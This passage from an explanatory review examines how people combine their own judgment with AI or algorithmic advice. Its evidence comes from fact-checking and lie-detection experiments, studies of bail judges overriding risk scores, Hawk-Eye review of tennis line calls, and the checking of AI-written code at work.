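Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of a statistical rule that combines people's reported probabilities with the AI's. The rule was 75.3% accurate, only two percentage points better than the AI alone. People who saw the AI's probability and made every decision themselves achieved almost none of that gain. From this comparison, the researchers estimate that at least 7.7% of these people's mistakes came from combining information badly.

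The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see. This was not quite true. People who saw no probability did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for them.

The researchers then used the same curve to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, it classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people saw the model's figures and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to a figure from the newer model as they did to one from GPT-4o. They may also understate how good the model is, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

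### Distrust or overconfidence

People can rely too little on an AI because they distrust it or because they trust themselves too much. In the fact-checking experiment, 29% of the statements that participants called certainly false were true, and 16% of the statements they called certainly true were false.

To separate the two explanations, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky compared people who saw the AI's figure with people who didn't. They estimated that correcting overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points and correcting neglect of the AI by only 0.1. This analysis was not preregistered, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

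In the formula used for the radiologists, the fact-checkers gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8. The next table applies both sets of weights to cases where the sources disagree. It assumes that the sources are independent and that yes and no start out equally likely.

| Chance of "yes" from own evidence | Chance of "yes" from AI | Bayesian agent | Radiologists' weights | Fact-checkers' weights |
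|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 79% | 46% | 60% |
| 20% | 85% | 59% | 32% | 30% |

Given the evidence in the bottom row, radiologists and fact-checkers would both wrongly answer "no", but for different reasons. Radiologists need a reason to take the AI more seriously, while fact-checkers need to learn that their own research is less reliable than they think.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to advice. The two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems, so they can't establish that expertise explains the difference.

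### Disclosing how often the AI is right

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested the simplest kind of disclosure, an accuracy figure. Its 545 participants read transcripts from a 1950s game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Each participant guessed the real person in five transcripts, saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. They told half the participants how many it had got right, but not which ones.

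| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Final accuracy, hidden | Final accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

Participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. Telling people the accuracy therefore made them switch less often to the recommendations of the two weaker AIs, but had little effect on how they used the strongest one.

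Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure protects people from a bad AI. Among people with the weakest AI, those without disclosure finished five points below their initial accuracy, while those with it finished about where they had started. However, both groups ended up equally accurate, because the informed group happened to start lower. The fall in switching is better evidence that disclosure helped, because people had little reason to follow an AI that was right on one transcript in five, which is worse than picking a contestant at random.

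People who knew that the strongest AI had three of the five answers right averaged 46%, well below the rational baseline, since copying the AI every time would have guaranteed them 60%. The researchers still call the result for this AI "good" because it raised accuracy by about ten points with or without disclosure.

Overconfidence can explain this too, because telling people about the AI corrects their beliefs about its accuracy but not about their own. Participants with the strongest AI thought, on average, that their own guesses had about a 60% chance of being right, but only 37% were. Someone who thinks they are right 60% of the time has no reason to switch to an AI that is also right 60% of the time.

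### Labels that help people choose an AI

People may also have to choose between several AI systems without knowing which ones work. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated this choice with 330 people in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. Participants made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and could answer each one themselves or delegate it to one of ten AIs. Good AIs were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. A correct answer earned 30 coins.

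In different groups, three, six or nine of the ten AIs were bad. Some participants saw no information about the AIs, while others saw a label with each AI's accuracy in earlier tests. All the good AIs and a third of the bad ones had high scores, so an AI with a low score was always bad, but one with a high score could be either. A final group, with nine bad AIs, also saw a second label that identified the one good AI.

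Erlei and colleagues compare participants with a Bayesian agent who wants to earn as many coins as possible. Suppose, as they do, that people are right 55% of the time on their own, which earns 16.5 coins per decision. A good AI earns 27 and a bad one 4.5. With six bad AIs and no labels, delegating earns

0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins,

so the agent should answer alone. With accuracy labels, four good AIs and two bad ones have high scores. Choosing one of these six at random earns 19.5 coins, and the agent should always delegate. The table shows the gain or loss from delegating instead of answering alone. (Some figures in the published table differ slightly, but all have the same sign.)

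| Bad AIs | No label | Accuracy label | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | +3.8 | +7.7 | not tested |
| 6 of 10 | −3.0 | +3.0 | not tested |
| 9 of 10 | −9.8 | −6.4 | +10.5 |

People responded to these differences much less sharply than the agent would. In the no-label and accuracy-label groups combined, people delegated 60% of decisions when three AIs were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. Accuracy labels had no detectable effect on how often people delegated, but they helped people avoid bad AIs and raised earnings by 36 coins per ten decisions with three bad AIs and 24 with six. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

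The labels that produced those gains also raise the rational benchmark. A rational agent who knew how many AIs were bad would have earned about 39 more coins per ten decisions with the labels than without them when three AIs were bad, and 30 more when six were. By this calculation, people got most of the benefit of the labels but remained about as far from the benchmark as before.

Participants who saw both labels almost always picked the good AI when they delegated, but they delegated only 58% of their decisions. As a result, they earned about 20% less than they could have by delegating every time. They knew which AI was good, so missing information can't explain the loss. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain it.

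The bad AIs were also unusually inaccurate. Anyone who could reverse the answers of an AI that is wrong on 85% of yes-or-no questions would be right 85% of the time, but participants had to delegate before seeing the answers. Real AI products are more likely to differ by a few percentage points in accuracy, so choosing the wrong one would do less harm and be harder to notice.

### What each design can measure

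The four experiments with lay participants differ in how much they told people and in which beliefs they recorded.

| Experiment | Prior supplied | AI's accuracy supplied | Beliefs recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | No | Not on the prediction screens | Price estimates before and after advice |
| Fact-checking | Share of true statements | Calibrated probability for each statement | Probability for each statement |
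| Lie detection | One real person among three | To half of participants | Confidence in own guess, expected AI accuracy |
| AI market | Accounts conflict on the share of bad AIs | Depended on the group | Estimated number of bad AIs |

In the AI market, the prior that matters most is the share of bad AIs. Erlei and colleagues write in one place that participants who saw accuracy labels could observe this share, and in another that the researchers did not tell participants what it was. Participants with labels could have worked it out from the number of low scores. Those without labels could learn only from results, and their estimates did not improve over time. They overestimated the number of bad AIs when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

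None of the experiments reports reliance loss and discrimination loss as Guo and colleagues define them, but the results give some indication of which one changed. In the lie-detection experiment, disclosure probably reduced reliance loss with the weakest AI, because people followed it less, but not with the strongest, which they still followed too rarely. In the AI market experiment, the labels helped people choose better AIs but didn't correct how often they delegated. In the house-price experiment, the highlights may have reduced discrimination loss, but only with the AI that had more information to add.

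The experiments varied what people knew about the case or the AI, but none varied what people knew about their own accuracy. Fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and still overrated their own evidence. To test whether overconfidence causes under-reliance, researchers could tell one group only how often the AI is right and tell a second group both that and how often they themselves are right. If the second group relied more than the first on an AI that was more accurate than they were, that would support the overconfidence explanation.

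## Records of real decisions in courts, clinics and offices

In an experiment, researchers can choose the payoffs, control what participants see and record the right answer to every question. They can do none of this when a judge decides whether to jail a defendant before trial. The judge has goals and information that researchers can't observe. A defendant in jail also can't miss a hearing, so nobody learns what would have happened after release. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, gives similar examples from hospitals and firms. Researchers learn from a cardiac stress test whether a patient had a heart attack only if a doctor orders the test, and they learn how productive an applicant is only if a firm hires them. (The journal version of the paper appeared in 2024.)

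Records of such decisions are still worth studying because they cover experts with established habits, whose choices have serious consequences for other people.

### What a court record leaves open

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files and an AI recommends releasing all of them. The judge releases 60, of whom 12 miss a hearing, and overrides the AI by jailing the other 40. Whether those overrides were sensible depends on how many of the 40 would have missed a hearing, and on how bad a missed hearing is compared with jailing someone unnecessarily. In the table, the worse mistake adds two points to the loss and the other adds one. Each cell gives the loss from the judge's decisions, then the loss from following the AI.

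| Jailed defendants who would have missed a hearing | Missed hearing is worse | Unnecessary jailing is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 | 60 / 32 | 84 / 16 |
| 24 of 40 | 40 / 72 | 44 / 36 |
| 32 of 40 | 32 / 88 | 28 / 44 |

The court's records are the same in all six cases, but overriding the AI was better in three of them and worse in the other three.

The judge may also have had good reasons for treating defendants with identical files differently. For example, a relative in the courtroom may have promised to bring one of them back for trial.

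### Could any payoffs justify the decisions?

Rambachan tests whether any payoffs and any private information could make a judge's decisions rational, without estimating either. As in the umbrella example, a rational judge jails defendants whose chance of missing a hearing is above some threshold and releases those below it. No group of released defendants should then miss hearings at a rate above the threshold, and no group of jailed defendants should be one that would have missed them at a rate below it. This holds whatever the judge noticed in court, because an average of probabilities below the threshold is also below it.

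The test allows the threshold to vary with some characteristics, such as age, because a judge might be more reluctant to jail young people. It assumes that other characteristics, such as past missed hearings, affect only the judge's estimate of the risk. Without this assumption, a judge could have a different threshold for every kind of defendant, and the test could never detect a mistake.

The test also needs an upper limit on how many jailed defendants would have missed a hearing if released. New York's courts assign judges to cases almost at random, so a lenient judge's cases show how similar defendants behave after release. Suppose a lenient judge jails 5% of defendants with short criminal records, and another 8% go free and miss a hearing. Even if all the jailed defendants would have missed one, the rate for this kind of defendant is at most 13%. A stricter judge jails 20% of such defendants,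 and 6% go free and miss a hearing. At most 13 − 6 = 7% of the stricter judge's defendants, then, were jailed and would have missed a hearing, which is 7/20, or 35%, of those jailed.

Suppose the stricter judge also releases some defendants with long records, and 45% of them miss a hearing. If the same threshold should apply to both groups, the judge is making a mistake, because jailing more of the defendants with long records and releasing more of those with short ones would lead to better results.

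Rambachan applied the test to the 25 busiest judges in a sample of New York bail decisions from 2008 to 2013. He sorted defendants into ten groups by predicted risk, using a model trained on other judges' cases. The table shows how many judges failed, before and after correcting for the number of judges tested.

| Characteristics that may affect the threshold | Failed, uncorrected | Failed, corrected |
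|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

Rambachan concludes that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, based on five of the 25 judges he tested from a sample of 265. The true share among the 25 may be higher, because loose limits on the missing outcomes can hide mistakes. The most judges failed in the last row, even though a more flexible threshold should make decisions easier to justify. This may be because he also re-sorted defendants into risk groups when he changed that assumption.

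Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, warn that a judge could also fail the test because the assumption about payoffs is wrong. For example, the data don't include family circumstances. Suppose single parents are more likely to miss a hearing, but jailing them does more harm because of their children. A judge who knowingly released them could fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk.

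The judges who failed did not distinguish enough between low-risk and high-risk defendants. Their clearest mistakes all involved the riskiest and least risky fifths of defendants. In a simulation, Rambachan let an algorithm decide only those extreme cases. Under worst-case assumptions about the missing outcomes, the results were never worse than the judges' and were up to 20% better for some payoffs. Letting the algorithm decide every case made results up to 25% worse for some payoffs. As in the fact-checking experiment, the best policy was to automate the clear cases and leave the others to people.

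The test is about judges' own predictions, so it can show where an AI might help but not how judges would use its advice.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received an algorithm's risk scores and recommendations. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

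A judge who overrides the algorithm may just be more or less strict than the people who designed it. To remove this difference, Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's cut-off for each judge so that it would release the same share of defendants as the judge did. They then compared rates of misconduct (missed hearings or new arrests). If two policies release equally many people, the one with less misconduct also jails fewer people unnecessarily, so it is better however much weight one gives each kind of mistake. The mis-reliant benchmark similarly holds the reliance level fixed.

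The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Without assumptions about their behavior, the share of judges who are worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The researchers therefore estimated the missing outcomes from other judges' cases, since this city also assigns judges almost at random. Suppose judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct from 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 14%. Extending a straight line through these figures gives an estimate of 16% if all low-scoring defendants were released.

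On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm would have at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. However, the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably which ones beat the algorithm, so a court couldn't use them to decide which judges should be free to override it.

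Stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar files. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct rates.

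The law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could take the payoffs from the law instead of inferring them. The results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that the judges were pursuing other goals but doesn't rule it out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. A researcher who looked only at how often these judges followed the algorithm might conclude that they had come to trust it more.

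Advice can also change the personal consequences of a decision for the judge. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which bail judges received recommendations with cases in which they didn't. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One possible reason is that a judge who releases someone can point to the recommendation if the person commits another crime. Following the advice would then be rational for the judge even if it contained no new information about the defendant, just as skipping a check can be rational for an employee but bad for the employer.

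### Giving judges advice at random

A randomised trial can show whether advice improves decisions without first solving the problem of missing outcomes. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges in randomly selected bail hearings received the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants by age and criminal history, and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature. In the other hearings, judges received neither.

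Suppose each group contains 1,000 hearings, and judges release 750 people on a signature in each. Without the advice, 150 of these people miss court and 600 appear. With the advice, 130 miss court and 620 appear. Let N be the number in each group who would appear if released on a signature. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The number who face cash bail unnecessarily is N − 600 without the advice and N − 620 with it, so the total number of mistakes is

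without advice: 150 + (N − 600) = N − 450

with advice: 130 + (N − 620) = N − 490.

The advice prevents 40 mistakes, whatever N is. The researchers still have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, but they can repeat the calculation for other payoffs.

The next table uses the trial's actual counts.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge disagreed with the algorithm | 30.1% | 24.5% |
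| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges agreed with the algorithm more often when they saw its recommendation, but they demanded bail about as often as before, and the advice didn't significantly improve their accuracy. These are interim results from fewer than 2,000 hearings, so the trial could have missed a small benefit.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated that the algorithm alone would have made more mistakes than the judges, as would a large language model. In the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, most judges did worse than their algorithm. The two studies covered different cities and algorithms, and they also compared judges with algorithms in different ways. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, more often than the judges demanded it, and the researchers evaluated its recommendations without adjusting for this strictness. If both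 kinds of mistake count equally, cash bail is right only for someone who is more likely than not to miss court or reoffend. A strict algorithm can therefore score badly even if it ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of strictness by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate.

### Tennis umpires under review

Line calls in tennis avoid most of these problems because cameras can record where every ball lands. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) uses data from Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. From 2006, players could challenge a call, and Hawk-Eye could overturn it in front of the crowd. Officials make their calls before they see Hawk-Eye's result, so the study shows how people decide when an AI may correct them later, not how they use its advice.

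If officials wrongly call a ball in during a rally, reversing the call settles who won the point. But if they wrongly call it out, play has already stopped, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument.

The researchers compared 109 matches without review to 589 with it. The table shows mistakes per 100 balls that landed within 10 centimetres of the line.

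| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Ball first wrongly called in | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Ball first wrongly called out | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Wrong "in" calls left standing | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Wrong "out" calls left standing | 8.3 | 4.9 |

Tennis officials shifted towards wrongly calling balls in, the mistake that is easier to correct. The shift was clearest within two centimetres of the line, where the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points and the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1. The researchers found no overall decline in the accuracy of first calls, so officials don't seem to have become careless because Hawk-Eye could correct them. However, the error rate rose by 7.3 points on serves that landed within two centimetres of the line.

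Because we know whether each ball was in or out, a change in the mix of mistakes can reveal how much officials dislike each kind. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), an earlier version of the study, used a model of rational inattention to estimate that officials cared twice as much about wrong "out" calls under review as they had before. An official who had previously cared equally about both mistakes would now need to be two-thirds sure that a ball was out to call it out, instead of just over half sure.

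The main text of the 2026 revision omits this estimate. Almog and colleagues now say they can't separate officials' dislike of public reversals from other explanations, such as learning from Hawk-Eye's corrections. Tournaments also didn't adopt review at random. Among tournaments with data from both periods, the shift was about 30% smaller and not statistically significant.

The officials' response also changes how much review is worth. After challenges, 9.0 mistakes per 100 close balls remained, whereas about 10.2 would have remained if the officials had made the same first calls as before. But their response makes review less valuable if reversals themselves do no harm and a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call.

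### How much people check at work

In clinics and offices, frequent departures from recommendations can come from either poor judgment or expertise. Angelova and colleagues report a 2018 finding by Hoffman, Kahn and Li that hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues found in 2021 that measurable differences between patients didn't justify most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. But in 2022, Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

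Checking is harder to observe than overriding, because an employee who accepts an AI's output may have studied it for an hour or not read it at all. Huang and colleagues, for example, had to assume that the clinician in their X-ray data chose the best level of effort. In the experiment with radiologists, researchers could at least vary what doctors saw, which they can't do with past hospital records.

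More detailed records would help. Suppose a programmer spends five minutes reviewing each of 200 AI-written changes in a month and finds 12 bugs, or one for every 83 minutes of review. By the customs clerk's rule, the reviews are worthwhile if finding a bug early saves more than 83 minutes of work or the equivalent in money.

Missing outcomes matter here too. If another eight bugs from those changes are discovered later, the programmer seems to have found 12 out of 20, a detection probability of 60%. But if ten more are still hidden, the true figure is 12 out of 30, or 40%. As with the customs forms, the employer can decide whether the reviews are worthwhile without knowing the detection probability, but needs it to know how reliable the finished software is.

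If the programmer reviews only changes that look suspicious, the ones they skip probably contain fewer bugs than the ones they review. Reviewing a random sample of the skipped changes would show whether those are worth checking too, and the customs clerk could do the same with high-confidence forms.
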